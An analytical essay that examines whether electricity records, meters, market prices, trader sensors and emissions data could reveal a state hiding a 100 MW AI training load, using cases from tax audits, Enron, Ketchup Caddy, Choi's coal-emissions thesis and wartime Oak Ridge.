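For example, a power station at A serves a city at B and a substation at C, and identical lines connect A to B, A to C and B to C. Ignoring losses, two-thirds of the power that A sends to either place takes the direct line and one-third goes through the other place. The city uses 150 MW. The host state declares 50 MW at C, but the test load raises the true figure to 150 MW.

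There are six meters, one at each node and one on each line, and only two unknowns, the loads at B and C. Suppose the meter at C falsely shows 50 MW and the other five are accurate:

| Meter | Expected if C uses 50 MW | Actual reading |
|---|---|---|
| Power station A | 200 MW | 300 MW |
| City B | 150 MW | 150 MW |
| Substation C | 50 MW | 50 MW (false) |
| Line A–B | 117 MW | 150 MW |
| Line A–C | 83 MW | 150 MW |
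| Line B–C | 33 MW towards B | 0 MW |

If these readings are weighted equally, the best fit is 175 MW at B and 100 MW at C. The false reading differs from this fit by 50 MW, and the others by at most 25 MW. When the operator removes the reading from C and recalculates, the remaining five are exactly consistent with a load of 150 MW there.

### Which meters have to be independent

The residual test assumes that errors are random and unconnected. If a single party controls all the figures, it can keep them consistent, and the test will not flag a problem.

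Independent meters restore the test if their readings are enough to work out the flows without the host state's data. In the three-node network, that takes two meters at different places. Suppose the verifier trusts only the meter at the power station and the meter on the line from A to C. The station meter reads 300 MW, which is the combined load of B and C. The line meter reads 150 MW. Since the line carries one-third of B's load and two-thirds of C's, B's load plus twice C's must be 450 MW. Subtracting the first total from the second gives a load of 150 MW at C. The verifier could therefore reject a declared load of 50 MW there, even if the host state controlled the other four meters.

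Any two of the six meters would be enough for this check, but two meters at the same place would not, because they measure the same quantity. Two copies of one reading would not be enough either. ERCOT and the retailer hold such copies when a wires company sends them its figures for a customer.

A single independent meter would provide only part of the information needed. At the power station, it would show that the country uses 100 MW more than the 200 MW declared, but not where. At C, it would detect this data center, but it would miss the data center if it were at B instead. A verifier with a tip from satellite images or an informant might therefore need only one well-placed meter. Without a tip, the verifier needs enough meters to cover every place where the load could be.

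In the simplified model used here, a network with 1,000 nodes needs 999 independent measurements to determine every flow. A host state would probably refuse to let a foreign body install that many meters, and they would be expensive to maintain. Metering every line into a city takes far fewer and gives a trustworthy total for the city, but the split among customers would still have to come from local records.

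The verifier also needs an accurate map of the network. *H* depends on which lines exist, how they connect and how easily power flows through them. The system operator normally supplies this information. Satellite images can confirm that a line exists, but not whether its switches were open on a given day. If the host state provides the map and readings from independent meters contradict it, the verifier may not know which is wrong.

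For the same reason, the number of meters is a poor guide to how far a verifier can trust a grid's records. A state utility with 10,000 meters can easily detect broken equipment, but the extra meters give no protection if its management orders staff to falsify the readings. They protect against such an order only when different organizations control them, which isn't always the case in competitive markets. In Texas, for example, the same wires company may maintain the meters at both a power station and a data center.

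## How many record-holders would have to lie

To hide the test load, a host state needs false figures, or silence, only from the organisations that know about it. Removing the load from the records in Texas would require about three of them: the wires company, which reads the site's meter; ERCOT, whose planners studied the connection; and the retailer, if the site has one. But the state might only have to fool these organisations if it passed the load off as a cryptocurrency mine, so their number matters only if they know that something is false.

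### The chance that somebody talks

Suppose each of *n* record-holders has a probability *p* of disclosing the truth in a given year, and that each acts independently. The disclosure could be deliberate, or it could be an accident, such as a correct figure that somebody forgot to change. All of them stay silent with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of exposure is

*P = 1 − (1 − p)^n*

Nobody knows what *p* would be for a secret data center. The table uses 5% as an illustration.

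| Independent holders | Exposed within one year | Exposed within three years | Time until the chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 14% | 13.5 years |
| 3 | 14% | 37% | 4.5 years |
| 12 | 46% | 84% | 13.5 months |

Twelve holders are clearly better than three, but the host state still has a slightly better than even chance of avoiding exposure for the first year. For a 90% chance of exposure within a year, the verifier would need 45 independent holders who all knew about the load. At this value of *p*, the strong form of the claim about markets looks hard to defend.

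The result also depends heavily on *p*. Three holders with a 20% chance each give 49%, more than twelve holders with a 5% chance each. A verifier might therefore gain more by making disclosure safer, for example by offering asylum to informants, than by preferring countries with more power companies.

### The effective number of holders

If twelve companies all take orders from one ministry, the ministry makes a single decision for all of them, and the chance of exposure may be little more than 5%. What matters is the effective number of holders, meaning the number of fully independent ones that would give the same chance of exposure:

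*effective n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − p)*

Suppose a country has twelve power companies. Five are state-owned and answer to the same minister, so together they count as roughly one. Four are private retailers that serve other customers and don't know about the site, so they count as zero. The other three are private, know about the load and can refuse an order to lie, so each counts as one. The effective number of independent record-holders is therefore about four, and the yearly chance of exposure is 19%, rather than the 46% it would be if all twelve counted.

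The retailers count as zero because a record-holder can't disclose a load it hasn't noticed. Suppose a retailer has a 1% chance of working out that a hidden load is behind its extra charges for unaccounted-for energy, and a 5% chance of telling the verifier once it has. Its yearly chance of disclosure is then 0.05%. Forty such retailers together have about a 2% chance, which is lower than the chance that a single company that knows about the site would disclose it.

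### Why large firms struggle to cheat on tax

Economists have used the same formula to explain tax compliance. Audits are rare and fines are fairly low in rich countries, so a purely selfish taxpayer should cheat far more than people do. Kleven, Kreiner and Saez (2015), in *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?*, argue that people cheat less because employers report their staff's wages to the government.

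A firm and its employees could agree to underreport wages and share the tax they save. The model predicts that nobody would pay tax if everyone could make a binding promise never to tell. But a large firm needs accurate books to run its business, and many employees see them. Each has some probability ε of revealing them, whether from a grudge, a guilty conscience or a mistake. With *N* employees, the chance of exposure is 1 − (1 − ε)^*N*.

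Whether evasion is profitable also depends on the fine. A firm that evades a dollar of tax saves a dollar, but if caught it repays that dollar plus a fine of θ dollars. Evasion is therefore profitable only while the chance of exposure is below 1/(1 + θ). If the fine equals the evaded tax, that threshold is 50%, and at ε = 5% a firm with 14 employees has crossed it. If the fine is half the tax, the threshold is about 67%, and a firm needs 22 employees to cross it. In the model, firms smaller than the cutoff evade all their tax, and larger firms evade none.

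A host state faces a similar choice. If it cares only about expected gains and losses over one year, it will hide the test load unless it would lose more than 1/*P* times the data center's value if exposed. The loss has to be about 2.2 times the gain with twelve independent holders at 5% each, 7 times with three, and 20 times with one. A government that thinks advanced AI will decide its future may value the data center so highly that no realistic penalty would deter it. A state that has finished training a model can also keep a copy after being exposed, whereas a tax evader who is caught has to repay the money.

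In the theory, the chance of a leak depends on how many people know the secret, not how many companies employ them, which weakens the argument about markets. Suppose 60 employees of a state utility know about the test load, and each has a 1% yearly chance of revealing it. The chance of exposure in a given year is then 45%. With twelve private companies and two informed employees at each, it would be only 21%. The single utility is safer for the host state only if it can limit the secret to fewer people or make them more afraid to talk.

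Anyone hiding AI computing would certainly try to limit how many people know. In another version of the model, employees know only about their own false wage reports, so the firm cheats only for a few of its highest-paid staff to keep the number who know below the cutoff. Kleven, Kreiner and Saez compare this with illegal tax shelters, which only a few accountants may understand. A competitive market makes this harder because each company that has to falsify its figures needs at least one person who knows, whereas a single utility could have one small team alter the figures for every department.

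The model also covers rewards for informants. If *N* people share the gain from cheating equally, any one of them does better by informing when the reward is more than 1/*N* of that gain. The US tax authority's reward programme pays 15–30% of the revenue recovered in large cases. At 15%, a member of a conspiracy of seven would already gain more by informing. The real threshold is probably higher, since informants can lose their jobs and fall out with their colleagues. But power company staff would get little or no share of what a state gains from secret computing, so a verifier's reward would have to outweigh only their fear and loyalty.

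### A second reporter and an independent one

Danish tax audits provide good evidence that people hide little of the income that someone else also reports. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers, a random half of whom were thoroughly audited. The auditors found substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer had reported, but very little on income that an employer or bank had also reported. Kleven, Kreiner and Saez cite similar results from the US tax authority, which estimated evasion at 56% for income with little or no outside reporting and below 5% for income with a lot of it.

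Random audits of Danish firms in the same project also fit the theory about employees. Detected evasion fell steeply as the number of employees rose. It was 4.7% in firms with no employees, and the true figure was probably much higher, because auditors can't find all the cash a small business keeps off its books.

However, the experiment randomised who was audited, not which income had a second reporter. Wages and self-employment earnings differ in other ways, including how easily people can take them in cash, so outside reporting may not explain the whole gap. The Danish government also wanted the correct figures, whereas in the case of the test load, the government that collects the reports is hiding the load.

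Even when third parties report honestly, taxpayers may lie about an item that only they report. Kleven, Kreiner and Saez cite research in Ecuador, which found that outside information can lose some of its effect when taxpayers make offsetting changes elsewhere in their accounts. A host state could do the same with line losses. It could accept every figure that the generators report and add the missing 100 MW to its estimate of losses, which no other company measures.

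*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested independence more directly. Industrial plants there hired private auditors to report on their pollution, so each plant already had a second reporter. For two years, the researchers assigned auditors at random to some of the plants, paid the auditors from a central fund and had a random selection of their readings rechecked. The control plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

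Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true emissions were typically higher. Duflo and colleagues found that auditors reported more truthfully under the new terms. Harvard Business School's *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, a summary for managers, states that falsely favourable reports were 80% less common under the new terms and that the factories with independent auditors improved their performance over time.

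This result is more useful to a verifier than the Danish one because both groups of plants had an outside auditor and only the auditor's independence differed. An auditor whom the plant could dismiss added little to the formula's effective number of holders. The experiment changed how auditors were assigned, paid and rechecked all at once, so it can't show how much each change mattered.

An agreement on AI could copy all three by having the verifier choose at random which substation meters to test, pay the testers itself and recheck some of their results. If the host state's energy ministry ran the same scheme, the testers would again depend on the party they were supposed to check.

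### Enron's imaginary demand

Many companies in California's electricity market held overlapping records when Enron, a Houston energy trader, began to exploit the market. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) required each participant to submit a next-day schedule in which planned supply matched planned demand. According to the Los Angeles Times (2002), Enron realised that the state's utilities habitually understated their demand, so the market would need extra power at the last minute, and Enron wanted to sell it.

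To do so, it scheduled demand that didn't exist. If Enron's customers were going to use 300 MW, Enron could schedule 1,000 MW of demand and 1,000 MW of supply, which satisfied the rule. The next day, the unneeded 700 MW arrived on the grid, and CAISO paid Enron the real-time price for it. Enron's traders called this strategy "Fat Boy". CAISO's *Analysis of Trading and Scheduling Strategies Described in Enron Memos* (2002) found that Enron routinely overstated demand by 500 to 1,000 MW during 2000, five to ten times the test load.

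The false schedules conflicted with the meter readings of Enron's customers. CAISO held both sets of figures and later plotted them side by side for every month of 2000 and 2001. But its operators ran the grid from the supply and demand they could see in real time, and the extra power did arrive. Enron's overstatement also offset part of the utilities' understatement, so the total schedule came closer to actual demand. A verifier looking only at national totals could likewise miss two false figures that offset each other.

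Competitors did look for manipulation. Southern California Edison, one of the utilities, had a three-person team monitoring the market. On 17 August 2000, the team gave a memo to investigators from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the national regulator, according to the Los Angeles Times article *FERC Told by Edison of Market Rigging by Enron* (2002). Much of the memo concerned false congestion on power lines. In one case, Enron had scheduled 2,800 MW on a line that could carry 15 MW. FERC's staff reported in November that manipulation was possible, but gave no specific examples and named no companies.

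Comparing records gave Edison grounds for suspicion, but it took documents from inside Enron to expose the whole scheme. Enron's overstatements fell sharply at the end of 2000, then resumed from August to November 2001, a year after Edison's warning. The company went bankrupt in December, and Electricity Forum reports that this prompted FERC to investigate Enron's role in the western markets. In spring 2002, Enron's new managers found internal memos describing the strategies and gave them to FERC, which published them in May, roughly two years after the false schedules had become routine.

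Some companies that might have objected were taking part. According to the Los Angeles Times (2003), a later FERC report implicated Glendale's city utility in inflating demand and creating false congestion through partnerships with Enron and another trader. Enron couldn't give Glendale orders, but it could offer a share of the profits, and a host state could do the same with a private wires company.

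### Customers who did not know they were customers

The Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO) runs the grid and wholesale market in much of the central United States. It pays large electricity users to be ready to cut their consumption in an emergency, an arrangement called demand response. Other firms can sign up these users and sell their combined reductions in a yearly auction.

Philip Mango, an energy salesman, entered this business through Ketchup Caddy, a company he created to sell a car accessory. According to FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalties* (2024), his partner wrote a program that collected customer data from the website of Ameren Illinois, a power company. Mango then registered some of these customers with MISO without telling them. MISO accepted a "mock test" in place of a real reduction, so the partner looked for hours when a customer's use had happened to fall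 and graphed them. Ketchup Caddy sold 211 MW of reductions in the 2019 auction, 303 MW in 2020 and 372 MW in 2021.

The registrations implied contracts that the customers had never signed. Any customer could have exposed this, but none knew about it. MISO compared the registrations with one another and rejected customers who had already enrolled through another firm, but this check could not detect a false claim to a customer whom no other firm had registered. A letter to each customer would probably have ended the fraud in its first year.

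Other suppliers lost about $17.6 million because the imaginary reductions lowered auction prices. That gave them a strong reason to object, but they could see only a somewhat lower price. Texan retailers paying for a missing load would be in much the same position.

An anonymous tip to MISO's hotline exposed the scheme, accusing Ketchup Caddy and another company of registering customers without their agreement. FERC began investigating in April 2021, according to S&P Global. By then, Ketchup Caddy had been collecting payments for about 22 months, and it kept collecting them until MISO removed it from the market that October. Very few people seem to have known enough to inform on Mango. He had learned the method from an employee of the other company, and he admitted that he had kept even his own partner "in the dark".

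These cases fit Kleven, Kreiner and Saez's theory better than they fit the idea that comparing accounts exposes falsehoods in markets. Both took about two years to discover, and the decisive evidence came from internal memos in one and a tip in the other. False claims can also succeed when more money is involved. In April 2026, FERC found that American Efficient had taken nearly $500 million from US consumers for fake energy-efficiency resources.

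But two famous frauds are a poor sample. Routine checks stop many false claims before anyone hears of them, as MISO's did with the duplicate registrations, and frauds that nobody has exposed don't appear in the record. Enron and Ketchup Caddy also invented things that existed only on paper, whereas the test load is a real building with a high-voltage connection. The people who built it would know it was there.

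### When a government orders the silence

Enron and Mango had no legal power to stop anyone from talking, but a government has. If a secrecy law cut each record-holder's yearly chance of disclosure from 5% to 1%, the yearly chance of exposure with twelve independent holders would be 11%, which is lower than with three holders and no such law.

The law would also link the holders' decisions even if no ministry controlled them. Suppose there is an even chance that the law silences everyone and an even chance that it fails and each holder has a 10% chance of talking. The average is still 5%, but the chance that at least one of twelve holders talks falls from 46% to 36%. Adding more holders can't raise it above 50%, because half the time nobody talks.

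Kleven, Kreiner and Saez mention a similar exception to their theory. Organised crime can enforce silence by threatening severe retaliation, whereas an ordinary firm can't. A state that can imprison informants is more like a criminal group than a firm in this respect. Governments have kept much larger workforces quiet in wartime.

An informant would also have nobody safe to tell at home. Mango's accuser could use a hotline, and FERC could then question him and his partner and impose fines. In the host state, the government that owns the data center might also run the hotline, and contacting a foreign verifier could count as espionage. The verifier would need to check tips without relying on the host state's police or regulators, for example through satellite images followed by a right to inspect the site.

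Defenders of the claim about markets could reply that courts limit what a government can order. A private wires company might challenge an instruction to falsify its readings, and even a closed hearing would reveal the secret to judges and lawyers. But this protection depends on the courts, so a country with many private power companies could still lack it if no court would hear the case. The protection is also weaker if judges usually defer to the government on national security.

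Foreign shareholders are another possible limit, because the host state can't easily punish a parent company's directors abroad. But those directors would first have to learn about the load. A retailer's accounts would normally combine the test load's bill with those of other customers, and a secrecy order would forbid local managers to explain it. The host state also chooses where to build, so it could avoid foreign-owned networks and put the data center in the area of a domestic company it trusted, perhaps a city utility. The relevant effective number is therefore the one for the most compliant area, not the national average.

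Employees who leave are harder to control. If 20 people in the power sector know about the test load at any time, and four of them leave and are replaced each year, then after five years 40 people will know, and half of them will no longer work for the companies involved. Some may have moved abroad, where the secrecy law is hard to enforce. State utilities lose staff too, but an engineer who falls out with a national monopoly may have no other employer in the industry, while one in a competitive market can move to a rival and so has less to lose by talking.

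## Prices and traders as outside observers

Wholesale prices might reveal the test load even if everyone who knew about it kept quiet. In Texas and several other US markets, the operator calculates a separate price for each point on the grid. This nodal price is the cost of supplying one more megawatt-hour at that point with the power stations and lines available. ERCOT sets this price before the settlement readings arrive, so deleting the test load from those readings would not hide its effect on the price.

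### An example with two nodes

Suppose power costs $20 per MWh to generate at A and $60 at B, and the line from A to B can carry 300 MW. The host state declares 280 MW of demand at B. The line can bring all of that from A with 20 MW to spare, so the price is $20 at both nodes. The test load raises demand at B to 380 MW. The line now carries its full 300 MW, and B's own power station produces the other 80 MW. Any further demand at B would also have to be met at $60, so the price there rises to $60 while A's stays at $20.

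The other customers at B, or their retailers, now pay $40 more for each of their 280 MWh, or $11,200 an hour in total. They pay this even if the test load is falsely labeled and pays its own bill. People at B might well ask why their power had become so expensive, but a new cryptocurrency mine would explain the increase equally well.

A price of $60 at B also has innocent explanations:

| Case | Demand at B | Line limit | Flow from A | Output at B | Price at B |
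|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared demand only | 280 MW | 300 MW | 280 MW | 0 MW | $20 |
| Test load added | 380 MW | 300 MW | 300 MW | 80 MW | $60 |
| Operator lowers the line limit | 280 MW | 250 MW | 250 MW | 30 MW | $60 |
| Heat wave | 310 MW | 300 MW | 300 MW | 10 MW | $60 |

Operators lower a line's limit for many reasons, such as nearby repairs or hot weather, which reduces how much power the line can safely carry. A power station failure at A is easier to recognise. If A could produce only 200 MW, B's station would have to supply any extra demand at either node, so both prices would rise to $60.

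Prices often separate like this. The Southwest Power Pool (SPP) runs the grid and wholesale market from Oklahoma to the Dakotas. In September 2021, its average day-ahead price for peak hours rose to $52.21 in the south and fell to $33.31 in the north. S&P Global (2021) attributed the higher prices to warm weather. A verifier who saw only the prices could not have told whether a hidden load had contributed.

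The test load changes the price at B only when other demand there is between 200 and 300 MW. Below 200 MW, the line can carry all the power B needs, and above 300 MW, the price is already $60. Although the load runs day and night, it might affect the price for only a few hours a day. The host state could avoid even that effect by building the data center at A, where cheap power is plentiful. It could also keep B's price at $20 by paying B's power station $40 per MWh to offer its output at $20, which would cost about $2.3 million a month.

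There is evidence that data centers raise prices when enough of them arrive. Crampes and Estache (2026), in *On the predictability of the effects of data centers electricity demand shocks*, cite research that found the whole industry's growth raised Virginia's wholesale prices by about 7% between 2015 and 2024. One 100 MW site would usually have a much smaller effect. Their own model predicts that a large data center will make existing customers worse off at first, but it leaves out the limits on power lines, which matter most in the example above.

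### Why traders install their own sensors

The three cases with a price of $60 have different physical flows. Adding the flow from A to the output at B gives the demand at B, which is 380 MW with the test load, 280 MW with the lower line limit and 310 MW in the heat wave. If the host state ordered the operator to announce a false limit of 250 MW, anyone who measured 300 MW on the line would know the announcement was untrue.

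Traders have a financial reason to take such measurements. If a trader learns before others that a power station has failed, they could buy 100 MWh at $20 per MWh, sell it at $60 and make $4,000. Some regulators, including those in the European Union, also watch for market manipulation, but they don't profit from being first.

Genscape, a US company, sold traders real-time data on the output of power stations, which it monitored with devices placed nearby. Two energy traders founded the company in 1999 because they were frustrated by the lack of transparency in the US electricity market, according to Energy Risk's *Pioneers power*. The Electricity Forum's *Genscape adds Texas power plant to monitoring system* reports that when Genscape expanded into Texas, it also offered infrared photographs of power stations, which it used to determine whether a station was running and to estimate its output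 in megawatts. In Britain, it monitored 14 important transmission lines across the Scottish border and in Greater London and combined the readings with official data on each power station, according to WatersTechnology's *Genscape Brings Power Supply Monitoring Data to UK Market*.

Most of the power sensors measure magnetic fields. The field around a line grows with the current, and the voltage stays nearly constant, so a sensor on the ground nearby can estimate the power without touching the line. On a 138,000-volt line, the test load would add about 420 amperes to each wire.

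The network still operates. Wood Mackenzie, an energy research company, bought Genscape in 2019. Wood Mackenzie's *Trading Analytics* puts the current total at 8,300 sensors, including those at oil and gas sites, and lists commodity trading houses, utilities and hedge funds among the customers. In Europe, the company advertises more than 1,300 magnetic monitors and 50 infrared ones, covering over 270 transmission lines and 400 generating units or companies. Its *Seeing the Grid Before the Market* claims that the sensors often show grid conditions before the operators report them. These are a vendor's claims about its own product, though customers with money at stake would probably notice if the readings were usually wrong.

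This company is an unusually good independent source of records for a verifier, because it takes its own measurements and its income depends on their accuracy. Sensors on the line from A and at B's power station would provide the two independent readings needed to calculate demand at B, and the verifier could get them by buying a subscription.

But the sensors are where traders want them, mainly at power stations and on major lines, and few traders would pay to monitor the line into one factory or data center. A trader who noticed an unexplained 100 MW would also have a reason to keep it secret, because the information loses its value once everyone has it. Traders would not care what the customer did with the power. Wood Mackenzie describes its network as the product of more than 25 years of "negotiated access", and the host government could ban the sensors or order landowners to refuse access.

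### Where nobody publishes a price

If one utility supplies a whole country at fixed tariffs, a trader can't profit from knowing that a power station has failed, so a private company has little reason to install sensors there. The main exceptions are likely to be cross-border lines, which traders in a neighbouring market may want to monitor if the utility sells power there.

Some fuels also have a world price even when the electricity made from them does not. Wood Mackenzie monitors gas flares by satellite in 23 oil-producing countries to check whether governments are keeping to agreed production limits. It also tracks tankers. A trader might therefore watch a state utility's imports of liquefied natural gas, whether or not the country has an electricity market. But a gas-fired power station supplying the test load would use only about one tanker load every seven months, which would be easy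 to miss in a large country's imports. If the country burned its own coal instead, traders would have no fuel imports to watch.

Competitive markets therefore add an observer that a closed system probably lacks. They also publish price data that outsiders can combine with other public records.

### Looking for AI training in coal emissions

In *The Hidden Environmental Footprints of Large-Scale AI Training*, a master's thesis at Columbia University, Choi (2026) tried to do this for two Google data centers. Choi wanted to estimate pollution, but a verifier could use the same method. One data center is in Mayes County, Oklahoma, where Choi thinks Google trained the language models GLaM and PaLM between November 2021 and February 2022. The other is in Council Bluffs, Iowa, which Choi links to the training of Gemini 1.0 in 2023.

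Choi first needed to know which power stations would respond to extra demand at each site. Engineers would calculate this from the electrical properties of the lines, but the US government treats that information as sensitive and refused Choi's request for it. Choi used nodal prices instead. The part of a node's price that comes from congestion is

*congestion price = s₁η₁ + s₂η₂ + …*

with one term for each congested line. Here *s* is the change in the line's flow when the node uses one more megawatt, and *η* is the saving from one more megawatt of capacity on that line. In the two-node example, B has a single term, with *s* equal to 1 and *η* equal to $40. Nodes that depend on the same lines have congestion prices that rise and fall together.

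For Oklahoma, Choi took congestion prices from January 2020 to September 2021 and reduced them to at most ten common patterns, which explained about 80% of the variation. Choi then scored each power station from −1 to 1 on how closely its prices followed the same patterns as prices at the data center's node, counting scores of at least 0.67 as electrically close and those between −0.1 and 0.1 as distant. The close coal plants averaged about 40 km from the data center and the distant ones 633 km, although the calculation did not use location. Published prices can therefore give a verifier a rough substitute for the network map that a host state might withhold.

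Choi next used hourly emissions from a public US government dataset to compare the two close coal plants in Oklahoma with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of 17 distant coal plants. The weights were set so that the mix followed the close plants' emissions trend as well as possible from January 2020 to October 2021. Choi attributed any emissions from the close plants above the mix's predicted level after that to AI training.

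Each close plant emitted an estimated 151 kilotons of extra CO2 in November 2021, 114 in January and 130 in February. The total for two plants over those three months is about 0.8 million tons. The estimate for December was not statistically significant at the 5% level, even though Choi expected December to be the busiest month. When Choi repeated the analysis with the logarithm of emissions, only December was significant at that level. It is hard to place much confidence in the result because the significant months change with how emissions are measured.

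### Does the power add up?

The nearby coal plants emitted about 1 ton of CO2 per MWh, so 0.8 million tons corresponds to roughly 790,000 MWh. That is an average of about 370 MW above expected output if the plants generated it in the three significant months, or about 275 MW if they generated it over all four months of supposed training.

Google's measurements imply a far smaller load. *GLaM* (2021), the paper that introduced that model, reports 326 watts per chip for the TPU v4, the Google chip used for both models. Cooling and other data center overheads added 11%. At that rate, PaLM's 6,144 chips would draw about 2.2 MW including overheads, less than a hundredth of what the emissions imply. PaLM's power use per chip may have differed somewhat, but not by a factor of 100.

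Total energy use supports the same conclusion. *TPU v4* (2023), Google's paper on the chip, reports that PaLM trained for 50 days, so it would have used about 2,700 MWh. GLaM used 456 MWh. Even if all of that electricity had come from coal, training the two models would have caused about 3,100 tons of emissions, or 0.4% of Choi's estimate.

Other computing at the site doesn't account for the 275 MW either. *TPU v4* states that Oklahoma housed all eight of the TPU v4 supercomputers that Google offered through its cloud service. Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, give 4,096 chips for each, so all eight would draw about 12 MW. Reaching 275 MW would take about 185 such machines, and Google had deployed only "dozens" anywhere by 2023. Google may have expanded its ordinary services in Oklahoma at the same time, but that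 would not be AI training, and an increase of 275 MW within a month would be extraordinary.

The dates are also wrong for GLaM. Google trained it in August and September 2021, before Choi's supposed start date and within the period meant to show the plants' normal behaviour.

The Iowa result fails a similar test. Choi estimates about 0.8 million tons of extra CO2 from three coal plants in June and July 2023, significant only at the 10% level. At 1 ton of CO2 per MWh, this implies average extra generation of about 540 MW, but Choi considers 100 to 300 MW plausible for the entire data center.

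One possible defence is that coal plants can't run at 2 MW, so a small load might lead the operator to start a large unit, and other power stations would then produce less. This could explain a big change at one plant, but SPP's demand had peaked at over 46,000 MW that September, and it is hard to believe that 2 MW kept two coal plants running for months. If it had, most of the extra emissions would have replaced emissions elsewhere, so Choi could not count them all as caused by AI.

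Fuel prices are a more likely explanation. Gas was expensive in 2021, and an SPP spokesperson told S&P Global that coal had replaced some gas generation because it was cheaper. Coal's share of SPP's generation rose by 5 percentage points that year to 35.6%, according to S&P Global's *SPP Tracker* (2022). The synthetic control should remove any effect that was the same for all coal plants, but the two coal plants near the data center had been running very little, so they may have had more room to increase output. Choi's estimates for the larger gas plants nearby are negative in all four months, which is consistent with coal replacing gas, but none is statistically significant. With only two coal plants in the comparison, a repair schedule or a new fuel contract at one of them could also have produced the result.

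### Searching without a date

Choi's data seem to show an unusual change at two coal plants, which anyone in the world could have found without asking Google or the utility. But the data can't show why the change happened. Choi already had a site and dates from Google's announcements, so a rise in emissions at about the right time looked like confirmation. Comparing the size of the rise with the power the chips could use would have ruled them out as the explanation.

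A verifier looking for the test load would not know the site or the date. If it checked 50 areas in each of 24 months at the usual 5% significance level, it would make 1,200 comparisons and could expect about 60 false alarms in a country with no hidden data centers. It could use a stricter threshold, but then it would miss more real loads.

The test load might not trigger even the 5% alarm. If two coal plants supplied all of it, each would emit about 36 kilotons more per month, roughly a third of the smallest increase that Choi found significant at that level. If gas or hydroelectric plants supplied part of it, the increase at the coal plants would be smaller.

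## Two nuclear-era cases: Oak Ridge and the Urals

In the 1940s, the United States and the Soviet Union each built secret plants to enrich uranium, which means raising its share of uranium-235, the form used in bombs. The process took hundreds of megawatts, so good power data would have given a foreign government a strong hint of what was going on. The American plants stayed secret from the public until August 1945, but the CIA estimated the power supply of the main Soviet plant to within about 10%, using a censored magazine photograph and more than 140 other sources. One would expect the reverse if democracies always had revealing power records and state-run grids never did.

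### How much power Oak Ridge used

The US Army started building the Clinton Engineer Works at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in late 1942. It chose the area largely because the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company, had electricity to spare. According to the official history by the Manhattan District, the Army organisation that ran the atomic bomb project, planners first expected to need 100 to 150 MW. By 1945, the site had equipment to deliver about 310 MW. The Army planned to use 200 MW of this at Y-12, a plant that separated uranium with magnets, and 80 MW at K-25, which pumped uranium gas through porous barriers. The town would use 23 MW, and two smaller facilities would use the rest.

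Many accounts claim that Oak Ridge used one-seventh of all US electricity. The figure comes from Kenneth Nichols, the officer who ran the Manhattan District. It also appears in a US Department of Energy booklet, *The Manhattan Project*, and on a sign at Oak Ridge that the National Park Service describes in *Oak Ridge Wayside*.

In *Kilowatts to Kilotons*, Reed checked the claim against wartime statistics. In August 1945, the peak month, the site used about 200 million kWh, an average of 269 MW. The country generated about 22.7 billion kWh a month, so Oak Ridge's share was 0.9%. One-seventh of national generation would have been nearly 4,400 MW, 14 times the site's capacity of 310 MW and more than TVA's total capacity of 2,507 MW. Reed suspects that Nichols was thinking of TVA, since 310 MW was about an eighth of its capacity. A scanned copy of the Manhattan District's history seems to put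 August's consumption at 300 million kWh, which would raise the share to only 1.3%, but that would average 403 MW, more than the site's equipment could deliver.

Oak Ridge therefore used a very large share of its region's electricity but a small share of the nation's, so an analyst with only national totals could easily have missed it.

Some of the power came from a 238 MW coal-fired station at K-25. The Army started work on this station before the uranium plant, partly because generators took so long to obtain. The station was also a hedge, according to OSTI, the Department of Energy's technical information office, because the Army could sell it to TVA if K-25 failed. Oak Ridge still depended on the grid. The station's boilers also had to supply steam to another uranium process, which left less for generating electricity, so the Army had TVA build an extra power line.

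TVA probably supplied most of the electricity. It billed the site $623,267 for August 1945. Power cost the site an average of $3.89 per MWh from October 1943 to the end of 1946. At that price, the August bill would cover about 160,000 MWh, or 80% of what the site used that month. The estimate is rough because TVA's price may have differed from the average.

### Who knew about the load

TVA knew how many megawatts Oak Ridge used. It designed and built most of the high-voltage lines, kept the design data for the main lines in its own files, reviewed the substation plans and sent the bills. But according to TVA's *Powering World War II*, even the agency's chairman did not know what the electricity was for until August 1945.

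Several private companies also handled the power. Stone & Webster, an engineering firm, built the two main substations and ran them until Roane-Anderson, a construction company's subsidiary, took over. Tennessee Eastman distributed power inside Y-12, Carbide and Carbon Chemicals did so inside K-25, and Monsanto ran the network at the site's laboratories. Including TVA, six organisations outside the Army knew about at least part of the load.

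Their records don't appear to have been false. Through the end of 1946, the site received or generated 4.72 million MWh, and the Manhattan District attributed only 2.6% of that to meter errors and unexplained losses. The average load was about 166 MW, so these errors and losses averaged about 4 MW. An inspector with access to these accounts would have immediately found a 100 MW load.

The Army kept the secret by fencing off the site and telling planners and builders only what they needed for their own work. Many people could know about the substations without knowing about the bomb. The same approach worked at Hanford, in Washington State, where the government built reactors to make plutonium. In January 1943, a government agency asked the Bonneville Power Administration, another federal supplier, to serve a "mystery load" there, according to the Northwest Power and Conservation Council.

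New power lines in Tennessee also had an innocent explanation. Alcoa ran the world's largest aluminium plant south of Knoxville, and TVA was rushing to build two dams, largely to supply wartime aluminium production. Anyone who noticed the construction could have assumed it was for aircraft aluminium. A host state that labelled the test load as a smelter would be relying on observers to make the same assumption.

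The secret did reach the Soviet Union through Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the process used at K-25. He knew what the plant was for, which nobody could have learned from TVA's bills.

### Would a market have exposed it?

After the war, the government did buy power for a uranium plant from private companies. The Atomic Energy Commission asked 15 of them to supply a new plant in Pike County, Ohio, and they formed a joint company to build the power stations. That company filed a proposal with the Securities and Exchange Commission to sell $420 million in bonds and notes. Time magazine reported on the financing and said the plant would need more electricity than New York City.

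Private finance can therefore create a public record that a state utility might never produce. But the government wasn't trying to hide the Ohio plant. If it had been, it could have paid for the power stations itself, as the Army did at K-25.

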